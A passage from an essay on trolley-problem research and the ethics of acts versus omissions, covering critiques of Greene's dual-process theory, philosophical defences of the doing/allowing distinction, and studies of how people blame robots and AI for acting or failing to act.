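Baron and Goodwin, who have criticised the model, think that participants often understand the stories differently from the experimenters. In one dilemma, doctors could kill a comatose patient, who will die anyway, to provide organs for five people with "health problems". The experimenters intended both the norm and the consequences to count against acting. *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making* explains that a participant could reasonably suppose that anyone who needs a transplant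 must be seriously ill, and that killing a dying patient to save five such people is justified. The model would count this answer as going against the consequences, even though the participant was weighing them.

Gawronski and colleagues responded by checking their data from eight earlier samples. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* reports that the changes in norms and consequences generally affected people's answers as intended in five of the six original stories. In the sixth, about an abduction, changing the norm had no significant effect in any sample. The check is a reasonable defence of the averages, but it can't show that each participant read each story as the experimenters did.

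The model also uses a single number for norms, whether they forbid killing or require a rescue. Foot thought that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. Someone who agreed with her might refuse to give the fatal medicine in either version, and send the student home only when the virus was mild. Those three omissions out of four would count as a general preference for inaction in the model, although they follow from a considered view about which duties are stronger. A high I score is therefore weak evidence that a person's inaction lacks a moral reason.

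### Real mice

Almost all of this research relies on imagined cases. Bostyn and colleagues (2018) instead showed participants in a laboratory an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They told participants that the five mice would get a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Other participants only read about the situation.

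Only 16% of those facing the cages left the button alone, whereas 34% of those who read about the choice said they would. People were more willing to act when the choice seemed real, as they were in the virtual reality experiments. Bostyn and colleagues had also given everyone ordinary sacrificial dilemmas beforehand, and the answers did not predict who would press the button.

This counts against using trolley questions to predict an individual's behaviour. Plunkett and Greene replied that researchers should use the dilemmas to find out which situations lead people to judge one way or the other, not which people will. That is a fair defence of Greene's experiments, which mostly compare situations, but it doesn't support using questionnaires to learn how the public would behave in an emergency. The experiment is also limited because the victims were mice, nobody expected them to die, and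 pressing a button is more like throwing a switch than pushing a man.

### Could any result refute the theory?

In December 2025, the psychologists Philip Quinlan and Dale Cohen published a broader critique, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. They argue that researchers can treat an answer as a sign of utilitarian or deontological reasoning only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody ever makes a mistake in applying it. If half the participants in an experiment throw the switch, researchers would usually report an even split between utilitarians and deontologists, but random answers would produce the same result. Quinlan and Cohen think the CNI model has the same fault, because it attributes an inconsistent answer to a tendency not being at work and doesn't allow for the possibility that the tendency was at work but went wrong.

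They also complain that defenders can explain away any result. If utilitarian answers are not slower, a defender can say that the dilemma did not arouse enough emotion. In Greene's 2004 scans, an area he had associated with emotion was more active during utilitarian answers, and he responded that the link between utilitarian judgement and cognition was less simple than it had seemed. There was a similar argument about patients with ventromedial damage. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza pointed out that the damage included an area that Greene's scans had linked to utilitarian judgement, so the patients should have become less utilitarian. Greene replied that their reasoning depended on another area, which was intact.

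Quinlan and Cohen prefer psychological value theory, a single-process theory that Cohen helped to develop. According to the theory, people try to save whichever side they value more, but their sense of each side's value fluctuates, so they gather impressions until one side is clearly ahead. The closer the values are, the more slowly people decide and the more often they choose the side they value less. Having to push somebody biases them towards inaction, so they need stronger evidence before they act. Quinlan and Cohen report that the theory accounts for over 90% of the variation in choices and response times in their experiments.

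That precision is impressive, and Greene's theory doesn't match it. But calling the reluctance to push a bias does not explain why people are reluctant to push somebody but not to throw a switch. The reason could be an emotional reaction to using force on somebody, in which case the two theories would overlap.

The three assumptions are also stricter than Greene needs, because he can test his theory as long as reasoning makes utilitarian conclusions more likely. If distraction had reliably made utilitarian answers rarer, that would have been evidence for him even if some participants answered carelessly. The prediction failed, which shows that at least part of the theory was open to refutation. Quinlan and Cohen make a stronger point when they ask what pattern of results all of the theory's defenders would now accept as refuting it. They ask the same of Cushman, who explains moral judgement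 through stored values and expected consequences but does not specify exactly when each system operates or how the two combine.

### Greene's revised theory

Greene changed his position in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Wim De Neys. De Neys had argued in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that people often intuit the answers that psychologists attribute to deliberation. Greene accepts that neither the utilitarian nor the deontological answer is reliably faster. He now thinks that both come to mind quickly, since comparing five lives with one takes little deliberation, and that people need further processing to choose between them.

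Greene still believes that different processes produce deontological and utilitarian answers. The deontological answer comes from a feeling that the action is wrong. This feeling responds to details such as whether the agent pushes or uses a switch, often without the person noticing. The utilitarian answer comes from explicitly understanding what each option would lead to. Greene adopts Cushman's distinction between model-free and model-based evaluation to describe the difference.

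Greene's main evidence is now the contrast between patients with ventromedial damage, who give more utilitarian answers, and patients with hippocampal damage, who in some studies give fewer. In 2022, Jack van Honk and colleagues reported that damage to the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in pursuing goals, also made people less utilitarian. If a single process produced both utilitarian and non-utilitarian answers, it would be surprising for damage in different places to shift people's judgements in opposite directions.

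A single process could still produce different judgements after different injuries, because it can have several parts. A person might give too little weight to the push after one injury and too little to the five lives after another. The patient groups are also small (Koenigs's team had six people with ventromedial damage), and Greene and Young had called the hippocampal result surprising only three years before Greene presented it as something the model-based account explains. The revised theory fits the evidence better than the original did, but it makes fewer predictions about how healthy people will behave.

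| Claim | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People accept the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Footbridge | Stands | Same order in all 42 countries |
| Personal force makes a killing seem worse | Stands | Found in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries |
| Personal force matters only if the agent intends the harm | Stands in the West, uncertain elsewhere | Results outside the West depended on which participants researchers excluded |
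| Ventromedial damage leads to more utilitarian answers | Stands, but the explanation is in dispute | Several patient studies agree |
| Two distinct processes produce the two kinds of answer | Revised | Greene no longer calls one fast and the other slow |
| Utilitarian answers show concern for the greater good | Revised | Some reflect a weaker aversion to causing harm |
| People take longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them | Failed | A few one-sided cases produced the 2001 result |
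| People give fewer utilitarian answers when they cannot think | Failed as a general rule | Average effect close to zero across 68 studies |

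## Do the findings show that the distinction between acts and omissions is a mistake?

Greene drew no moral conclusions from his first experiments, but he later argued that the same research gives us reason to distrust deontological judgements, at least about some problems. Whether this threatens the distinction between acts and omissions depends partly on how well that distinction can be defended without experiments. Philosophers who debate it usually write about doing and allowing harm instead, because the two distinctions do not always match, as with Foot's absent actor.

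### Smith, Jones and the bathtub

James Rachels published the best-known attack on the distinction in 1975. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expected us to agree that Smith is no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If most killings are worse than most failures to save somebody, some other feature, such as the killer's motives, must explain the difference.

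Psychologists used the same method to write two endings to the story of the tennis player. Most people who thought his intention was the same in both endings judged them equally bad, as Rachels would have expected, but a minority still thought the ending with the recommendation was worse.

Scott Hill objects that Rachels's cases differ in more than one way. Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let his cousin die. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill thinks this man is worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Another possible explanation is that the man seems especially cruel for killing a child who is already drowning.

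Shelly Kagan, who also criticises the distinction, found a more serious gap in the argument. Rachels assumes that if the difference between killing and letting die matters at all, it must matter in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That would be true if moral factors added up, but they may combine in other ways. If two factors multiply, for example, changing one makes no difference when the other is zero. So killing could be worse than letting die in many situations but no worse in Rachels's bathroom cases, where both men set out to kill.

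Warren Quinn thought Rachels had asked the wrong question, because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, even though an unjustified killing need not be worse than an unjustified failure to save. He compared this to the right to keep people out of your home. The police can override that right more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a citizen's. Smith and Jones both lack any justification, so they can be equally wicked even if drowning a child would require a much better reason than leaving one to drown. On this view, Rachels's cases show that letting somebody die can be as bad as killing them, but not that the two are equally easy to justify when other lives are at stake.

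### What counts as doing harm?

Kagan and Jonathan Bennett also asked defenders of the distinction to say what the difference between acts and omissions is. They argued that no answer both sorts cases roughly as we do and identifies something that matters morally.

We cannot reliably tell killing from letting die by asking whether the victim would have come to harm if the agent had never existed. That test works for the swimmer, who would have drowned without the bystander on the bank but not without the person holding their head under. It fails in Kagan's counterexample, where a new king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test wrongly counts the refusal as a killing. Asking what would have happened if the agent had merely been absent also fails. Frances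 Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death, when a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home with a sore throat. The prisoner would have died anyway, but the officer obviously killed him.

Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it by counting the other things the agent could have done. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm, because almost anything else they could have done would have left it alive. Someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car allows harm, because most of their other options, such as whistling or walking away, would not have saved it. The number of alternatives seems to have no moral importance, so on this account doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. Bennett thought that we feel otherwise because harm is usually harder to avoid when few of our options would prevent it. He saw no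 moral difference between two people who could have prevented a death equally easily.

Quinn replied with the case of Henry. If Henry keeps still, dust will settle on an electrical circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement at all will prevent it. Almost everything Henry could do would save Bill, so on Bennett's account he does harm by keeping still. Most of us would say he lets Bill die. Bennett answered that we wrongly assume a motionless person only ever allows things to happen, because we rarely meet situations in which keeping still is almost the only way to bring something about. He is right that stillness is a poor guide. A man sitting on somebody's chest can suffocate them by staying where he is, just as the soldier blocked the radio message by standing still.

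Howard-Snyder's example of two assassins is harder for Bennett to answer. The first shoots the victim, but the second would have fired if the first had hesitated. Most of what the first assassin could have done would still have led to the victim's death, so Bennett's account implies that the first assassin merely allowed the death. If Bennett has described the wrong distinction, its lack of moral importance is weak evidence that the right one is unimportant too.

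### A say over one's own body

Many people share Foot's belief that our rights against interference are stronger than our rights to be helped, but a critic can ask why they should be stronger.

Quinn begins by supposing that harming someone is no harder to justify than failing to help. In that case, we may kill a person whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose. The man on the footbridge could refuse to die for the five, but we could kill him anyway, because five lives outweigh one. If only one other person stood to gain a little, we would have to leave him alone, but only because he would lose more than the other person gained. His refusal would make no difference in either case, so he would have no authority over what happens to him. Quinn concluded that the man's body would not really be his, and would seem "to belong to the human community", which could use it wherever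 it did most good.

Quinn's argument strongly supports the claim that people need some rights that the greater good does not automatically override, but it supports the particular rights he proposes less strongly. Howard-Snyder points out that we could also give people some say by making rights over the upper half of the body stronger than rights over the lower half. That division would be absurd, but Quinn does not explain why his own is any better.

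Woollard tries to provide the explanation. Suppose a woman's kidney would save a stranger. The kidney is not fully hers if others may take it, or if she must hand it over whenever somebody needs it more. She therefore needs both a rule against doing harm to her and permission to allow some harm to others. Woollard says a person does harm when a complete chain of suitable facts leads from the person's behaviour to something that belongs to the victim. This ties the distinction to ownership, as Quinn's argument requires, but it depends on which facts count as suitable. A review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that her account seems unable to accommodate some clear cases of doing harm.

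None of these philosophers has to condemn the bystander who turns the trolley. Frances Kamm thinks it would clearly be wrong to turn it if there were five people on each track. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, turning the trolley in that case would be as acceptable as leaving it alone. On her view, if the bystander may turn the trolley towards one person, that is because saving five people is a good enough reason to do harm, not because doing harm needs no special reason.

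Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have raised a newer problem. A drive to the shops slightly changes other people's journeys, and over many years the effects may include deaths that nobody could have foreseen. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, perhaps we should do as little as possible. According to *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025), Mogensen and MacAskill argue that an equal chance of saving lives doesn't solve the problem, because doing good has no special moral significance to balance that of doing harm. Charlotte Unruh's solution depends on how an action affects each person's risk in advance, rather than on who is eventually harmed.

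### Greene's argument from personal force

Greene gives two reasons to distrust deontological judgements. He set out the first in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he described as a work in progress, and returned to it in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014).

The argument uses the finding that personal force makes a killing seem worse. In Greene's experiment, 31% approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole, compared with 59% when a switch beside him opened a trapdoor and 63% when the switch was somewhere else. Greene then argues as follows:

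1. Whether the agent uses personal force strongly influences people's judgements about trolley cases.
2. Whether the agent uses personal force is irrelevant to whether such actions are morally acceptable.
3. Therefore, something morally irrelevant strongly influences people's judgements about trolley cases, and those judgements are at least somewhat unreliable.

Experiments support the first premise, but the second is a moral claim. The philosopher Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, had already argued that in any good argument of this kind, the conclusion depends on the moral claim and the brain scans add no support. If we decide that a judgement responds to something morally irrelevant, it doesn't matter whether emotion or reasoning produced it, or whether these are separate processes at all.

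Berker also rejected three shorter arguments for Greene's conclusion. He argued that we cannot dismiss deontological judgements just because they are emotional, since emotions may help us to notice what matters. We also cannot call them unreliable shortcuts unless we already know the right moral answers, just as psychologists know the correct answers when they test people on probability. And if a judgement is suspect because the capacity behind it evolved, utilitarian judgements are suspect too.

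Greene agrees that science alone cannot tell us what we ought to do, and that his argument does not depend on neuroscience. He denies that this makes the experiments irrelevant, and compares his argument with one about juries. Research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. We need both this research and the moral premise that race should not matter to conclude that some of those decisions are unfair. Greene's reply is good but limited. Berker is right that the argument does not depend on the brain scans, but Greene is right that we could not have learned how much personal force affects our judgements by thinking about our own reactions.

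They also disagree about whether Greene has found what deontological judgements respond to. Kamm describes five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks the push is permissible, although Greene's 2001 definition makes the case "personal". Berker adds that the definition concerned not only closeness but also whether the agent started a new threat or redirected an existing one. Most people would agree that closeness is morally irrelevant, but starting a new threat is much more like what Foot meant by doing harm. Greene's later idea of personal force avoids this problem, because hardly anyone thinks it matters morally whether a killer uses a pole or a switch.

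Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show which judgements are wrong. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, accept Greene's three steps but point out, as Greene acknowledged in 2014, that people may be too sensitive to force in Footbridge or not sensitive enough to the harm in Switch. Thomson came to think that most people are wrong about Switch. In 2008, she withdrew her view that the bystander may turn the trolley. She argued that few of us would turn it onto ourselves if we could, and that we may not impose a sacrifice on a stranger that we would refuse to make ourselves. William FitzPatrick replied that the bystander cannot be morally required to make such an extreme sacrifice but still has a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths.

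In his notes, Greene argued that the mistake is more likely to lie with deontological judgements. Someone who counts lives reaches the same answer whether the man is dropped through a trapdoor or pushed with a pole, so counting lives cannot explain why personal force affects people's judgements. Berker responds to this kind of argument that counting lives may go wrong by ignoring things that matter, such as the fact that the five and the one are separate people with claims of their own. Experiments on personal force cannot settle that disagreement.

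### Killing without personal force

Greene's experiment gives little reason to reject the distinction between acts and omissions, because all four versions involve an act. A killer can also avoid personal force by using poison, a trapdoor or a switch. Even with the trapdoor, about four in ten of Greene's participants disapproved.

The lever cases in Cushman, Young and Hauser's study are a better test because neither agent uses personal force on the man. One agent drops him by pulling a lever, and the other lets him fall. People still judged pulling the lever to be less permissible, and that difference would remain even if personal force were proved irrelevant.

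Someone could adapt Greene's argument to acts and omissions. The first premise would be that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, which is well supported. The second would have to be that the difference between them is morally irrelevant. Greene could expect nearly everyone to accept that personal force is morally irrelevant, as nearly everyone accepts that a jury should ignore race. But Foot, Quinn and Woollard all reject the corresponding premise about doing and allowing harm, so the adapted argument would assume what it was supposed to prove.

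Explaining where an attitude comes from can weaken it without such a premise. Greene considers a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults, fell in love and cannot have children together. If people object only because of an aversion that evolved to prevent genetic disease, the objection seems to lose its point. Greene notes that we would still have a reason to condemn the couple if we had another justification that did not rest on intuition. Quinn has offered a justification for the distinction between doing and allowing harm, based on people's authority over their own bodies. It relies on the belief that our bodies belong to us, but that is not the belief he is trying to justify.

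Greene might answer that philosophers find such justifications afterwards, for judgements they would have made anyway. He says that people follow the distinction between doing and allowing without knowing why, citing Cushman, Young and Hauser, and treats this as evidence that deontological judgements are intuitive. But their study counts against his claim that people don't know why, because participants could usually say that one person had acted and the other had not.

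A different set of experiments gives a more direct reason to doubt the distinction. In a study from the 1980s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease that was expected to kill 600. One plan would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain plan. When another group was told that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% chose it. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and the wording can make the same death look like either. Some philosophers therefore suspect that we object more to doing harm than to failing to help only because harm looks like a loss and a failure to help looks like a missed gain.

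Kamm answers with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antidote before poisonous snakes reach the town. The driver can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six stand to lose their lives, so the case does not set losses against missed gains, but running the person over still seems wrong. The disease experiment shows that wording can mislead us about particular cases, which is a good reason to be careful with borderline ones, but it does not show that the whole distinction comes from wording.

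### Greene's argument from unfamiliar problems

The second argument is broader, and could apply to acts and omissions even if nobody uses personal force. Slightly shortened, Dale and Gawronski's version runs:

1. When we face an unfamiliar problem, we ought to trust controlled reasoning more than automatic responses.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Automatic emotional responses produce deontological judgements, and controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones.
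4. Therefore, when we face unfamiliar moral problems, we ought to trust utilitarian judgements more than deontological ones.

Greene defines unfamiliar problems as those "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". Global warming is unfamiliar in this sense, even though most of us have heard a lot about it, because nobody has learned by trial and error how to solve it. He therefore thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our automatic responses to it were right. Poverty in distant countries is another of his examples. We feel that we must rescue a child drowning in front of us, but not that we must send money to save a child on another continent. Failing to help either child is an omission, so this example concerns distance more than the difference between acts and omissions.

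In *Moral Tribes*, Greene applies the same idea to groups. According to his summary of the book in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017), our intuitions are a fairly good guide to getting along within a group, where the temptation is to be selfish. They are unreliable when groups with different values disagree, because each group's intuitions support its own side.

Dale and Gawronski attack the third premise, using results from the CNI model. Somebody who would pull the lever whether it saved five people or only one looks utilitarian in a standard dilemma, but ignores how many people benefit. When researchers separate such people from those who count lives, the results do not fit Greene's pairing of reasoning with utilitarian judgement.

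The CNI model has its own problems, but Greene also made the third premise harder to defend when he later conceded that both kinds of answer come to mind quickly. He could instead claim that deontological answers depend on a feeling that cannot adapt to the case. Bammel (2024) argues in *Greene’s dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* that even this would go too far if it meant that two separate brain systems produce the two kinds of judgement. If the brain works as one interconnected network, researchers can expect to find only differences of degree.

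The first two premises depend on being able to recognise an unfamiliar problem, and Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, questions whether we can sort moral problems into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Greene's definition refers to "inadequate" experience, so we seem to need to know when our responses are good enough before we can apply it. According to Bammel, Greene treats almost any moral question on which people's intuitions disagree as unfamiliar. That makes his definition easier to use, but it also makes it cover problems that are familiar. For example, people disagree about whether to tell a dying relative the truth, although families have long faced that choice.

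By 2017, Greene had a more useful test of when to trust an intuition. The philosopher Peter Railton had argued that intuitions can contain the lessons of long experience, as when a lawyer senses that she is losing a jury and changes her approach. Greene agreed, but said that good intuitions require a representative set of cases to learn from and feedback that reflects what we value. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not when ice fishing in Manitoba. He suggested that trolley cases give us "the right answers to the wrong questions", because pushing people off bridges nearly always does more harm than good in real life.

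### Are machines unfamiliar in Greene's sense?

People have more than a century's experience of vehicles that kill pedestrians, and a driverless car causes the same injuries as one with a human driver. But until recently nobody had to decide months in advance, for thousands of vehicles at once, which way a car should turn when its brakes fail.

Greene's test helps to show where our reactions might go wrong. We have learned to judge acts and omissions mostly by watching other people, and a person who acts often intends the harm more than a person who stands by, as participants assumed about the tennis player. Software that turns a car towards a pedestrian is no more malicious than software that keeps the car straight. If we judge the turn more harshly because turning usually reveals a worse intention, we are relying on experience of people that does not apply to software.

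There is reason to think carefully about what a self-driving car should do, but careful thought need not lead to a utilitarian answer. Greene says that the manual mode of moral thinking, or controlled reasoning, includes applying explicit rules and checking whether they are consistent. An engineer who reads Quinn and concludes that a car should not be steered into someone who was safe has used controlled reasoning as much as one who counts the deaths.

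She would still have to ask whether the reasons for the distinction apply to machines. Kamm argues that some of them do, because a machine can violate a person's moral status just as a human being can. Quinn's argument also applies to machines, since a pedestrian's authority over her own body does not depend on who or what runs her over. Other defences start from the agent's point of view. Samuel Scheffler, for example, argues that we cannot hold ourselves and one another to moral requirements without attaching special importance to what we do, as opposed to what we allow. A car that has no point of view cannot hold itself to moral requirements, so such a defence may apply only to the people who build and use it.

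The position of those people can be complicated too. Nathan Hanna discusses somebody who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. Keeping quiet seems worse than an ordinary failure to help, though it would not be a second killing. Hanna thinks the poisoner must give the warning even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning. But he thinks it would be wrong for her to drive over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain road to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink the tea. An engineer who discovers a fatal fault in software she has released, and can still send out a correction, is in much the same position, except that she never meant to hurt anyone.

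## Do people blame machines differently for acting and for failing to act?

To compare how people judge humans and machines, researchers usually write one story and change only who makes the choice. Any difference in how people judge the two is called a human-robot asymmetry. The first experiments found a large asymmetry when the choice was whether to throw a switch, which the theories of Cushman, Crockett and Greene had given little reason to expect.

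### The repair robot in the mine

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) set the trolley problem in a coal mine. Some participants read about a repairman inspecting the rail switches, and others about an advanced repair robot doing the same job. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering, and if it stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill them all. The repairman or robot can switch it to a side rail, where it would slow down and the four would live, but it would kill another miner who is working there in a headset and cannot hear it coming. As in Switch, his death would be a side effect.

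Participants then learned what the repairman or robot had decided. They said whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the repairman or robot deserved. The table gives the results of the second of two experiments, with blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Decision | Share who called it wrong | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman switches the train | 49% | 59.9 |
| Repairman leaves it alone | 15% | 11.7 |
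| Robot switches the train | 13% | 39.7 |
| Robot leaves it alone | 30% | 29.2 |

People blamed the repairman 48 points more for switching the train than for leaving it, much as research on omission bias would suggest. For the robot the gap was only about 10 points, and more people thought it was wrong to leave the train than to switch it. People blamed the robot less than the repairman for killing one miner, but more for letting four die. The two experiments had only 316 participants between them, divided among several versions of the story, so the true differences could be much smaller.

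Malle and colleagues also concluded that people expect a robot to sacrifice the one miner more strongly than they expect a human to. That is a claim about norms, meaning what somebody may or should do, and people don't always blame someone for breaking a norm. You might think that the repairman ought to throw the switch, but sympathise if he can't bring himself to do it. The evidence that people apply different norms to robots and humans was weak from the start. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the first experiment and found that 73.5% of participants would allow the robot to switch the train and 65.4% would allow the human to. Among 127 people, that difference could easily be chance.

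### Repeating the experiment

The asymmetry in blame has held up better, but it is smaller and less regular than the first figures suggested. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments with almost 2,000 Americans, most of whom saw drawings of the repairman or machine. In the first experiment, people blamed a mechanical-looking robot slightly more for leaving the train than for switching it, whereas they blamed the human much more for switching it. In the second and largest experiment, the asymmetry was not significant. People blamed both more for acting than for doing nothing, by 18 points for the human and 13 points for the robot.

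In the third experiment, the only way to save the four miners was to open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the track. The asymmetry returned, but it fell short of statistical significance among people who saw drawings (p = 0.08). In the first experiment, the asymmetry disappeared when the wording changed from switching the train onto the side rail to directing it "toward the single miner." This is a reason for caution in applying the results to real accidents, since news reports would mention the victim.

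Komatsu and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry was peculiar to Americans. They gave a Japanese translation of the original story to 503 people in Japan. They then ran the chute version in both countries at once and analysed answers from 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans. In both experiments, people blamed the human and the robot about equally for acting, but blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

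In the second of these experiments, the difference for inaction had a Cohen's d of 0.36, slightly smaller than the 0.45 for the difference between the tennis player's recommendation and his silence. The effect was larger among Japanese participants (0.42) than among Americans (0.24), and the American result was not significant by itself.

The table shows average blame in the experiments for which all four figures are available. The robots in the drawings are the mechanical-looking ones.

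| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues (2015), second experiment | 59.9 | 11.7 | 39.7 | 29.2 |
| *Which Robot*, first experiment, switch wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| *Which Robot*, third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| *Which Robot*, third experiment, with drawings | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
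| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and United States | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, people blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing. For the robot, the results ranged from 19 points more blame for acting to slightly more blame for doing nothing. So there is no general answer to whether people blame a robot more for acting or for failing to act, but there is good evidence that the difference is smaller for a robot than for a human.

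The source of the asymmetry also differs between studies. In the 2016 experiments, it came mostly from people being lenient towards a robot that acted, while in Komatsu's it came entirely from people being harder on a robot that did nothing. This difference may be related to some people's refusal to blame a machine at all. In the first 2016 experiment, about a third of those who judged a machine said it was not something one can blame, and they often gave it a blame rating of zero.

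Suppose a third of the people who read about the mechanical robot gave it zero blame. The others must then have given it about 36 points for acting and 47 for doing nothing to produce the averages of 24.0 and 31.4. Without the zeros, the robot would have received 12 points less blame than the human for acting, instead of 24, and 19 points more for doing nothing, instead of 4. Komatsu and colleagues left such people out of their averages, which could explain part of the change.

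Larger collections of studies support the later pattern. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), Malle and Scheutz reviewed much of the work and concluded that people hold humans and machines to the same norms when asked how each should decide. Komatsu and colleagues report that, across studies with more than 3,000 Americans, blame differed only when the human or robot did nothing. In 2025 Malle, Scheutz and others published thirteen studies as *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*. According to Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), these studies also found similar norms for both, but people blamed a human who chose inaction less than a robot that did.

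These studies share several authors, and other teams have had different results. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) also compared judgments of humans and AIs in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, people in their third experiment thought an AI deserved more blame than a human for acting in the trolley case, and considered its action less permissible. The researchers found no such difference in the footbridge case.

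Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people gave more blame to whoever had broken a norm, and that it made no difference whether this was a human or a machine. It is less clear that the robot in the mine broke a norm by failing to act, because many people think that switching the train would be wrong. People may be more likely to blame humans and machines differently when they are unsure what the right choice was.

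### Do people want machines to save the most lives?

The 2015 experiments suggested that people want robots to be more utilitarian than humans. Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff pointed out in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025) that simple cases like Switch may leave little room for such a difference, because most people already favour saving the larger number whoever is deciding. Some harder cases do show a difference. Chen and Xie report that in a 2023 study by Chu and Liu, *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, more people thought that a robot should make the sacrifice than thought that a human should when the victim was the means of saving the others.

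The chute story also divided people more evenly than the switch, and there the Japanese students treated the robot and the human differently. 51% would allow the robot to open the chute, but only 40% would allow the human. The Americans treated the two about the same (55% and 57%). Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this because the 42-country study linked reluctance to sacrifice anyone with friendships that are hard to replace, and people don't depend on a repair robot for friendship. But the prediction failed in their first experiment, where the difference between robot and human was about as large in the earlier American data as in Japan.

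People do not want machines to maximise welfare in every situation. Kneer and Viehoff asked about sharing scarce resources, where the fair choice may not do the most good. For example, a hospital might give every patient an equal chance of a ventilator, or keep the ventilators for patients most likely to recover. People were more likely to think that fairness should come before the greatest total benefit when an AI was making the choice than when a human was.

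People also don't always want a robot to save the greater number of people. In a series of experiments with 3,752 people, a robot or a human had to choose whom to rescue after an accident, and could not stand by. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. When all the victims were equally culpable, people judged the robot more favourably for saving two.

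In the mine case, a robot that leaves the train alone both fails to act and fails to save the most lives, so people could be blaming it more for either reason. The rescue experiments help separate the two because doing nothing is not an option. People in those experiments sometimes prefer that a robot save fewer lives, so the extra blame in the mine case cannot simply reflect a demand that machines always save the most lives.

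In experiments published in 2025, people approved less of withdrawing a patient's life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. They judged the two alike when the doctor decided to continue life support. Withdrawal is hard to classify as an act or an omission, because somebody has to stop the treatment but the illness then causes the death. If we count it as letting the patient die, the result looks like the one from the mine scenario, where people were harder on a machine that let people die.

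The resemblance may be superficial. In the mine, people criticised the robot for failing to intervene, but an AI doctor that carried on with treatment drew no extra criticism. The difference in how people judged human and AI doctors also disappeared when the doctor actively ended the patient's life at the patient's request. That fits the pattern from the mine too, but it may have more to do with the request than with the doctor's acting.

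Some people object to machines making moral decisions at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a 2018 paper by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reported nine studies that found this aversion even when the decision turned out well. The belief that machines cannot fully think or feel accounted for much of it. Bigman and Gray tried limiting the machine to giving advice, and making it seem more expert or more capable of feeling. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was hard to remove.

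Bigman and Gray's finding is compatible with the results from the mine scenario. They asked whether a machine should make the decision, whereas the repair robot story begins with the machine already in charge. A person could want a human to make the decision and still think that a robot alone at the switch should save the four miners.

### When people think about the programmers

The stories about the mine usually leave out the people who built the robot, but Chen and Xie included them. In their study, 1,002 American adults each read one of four versions and said whether switching the train was permissible and whether it should happen. The first two versions featured the repairman and the robot, as before. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth featured the same programmed robot, but participants judged whether the engineers may or should program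 it to switch the train.

| Whom people judged | Switching is permissible | Switching should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
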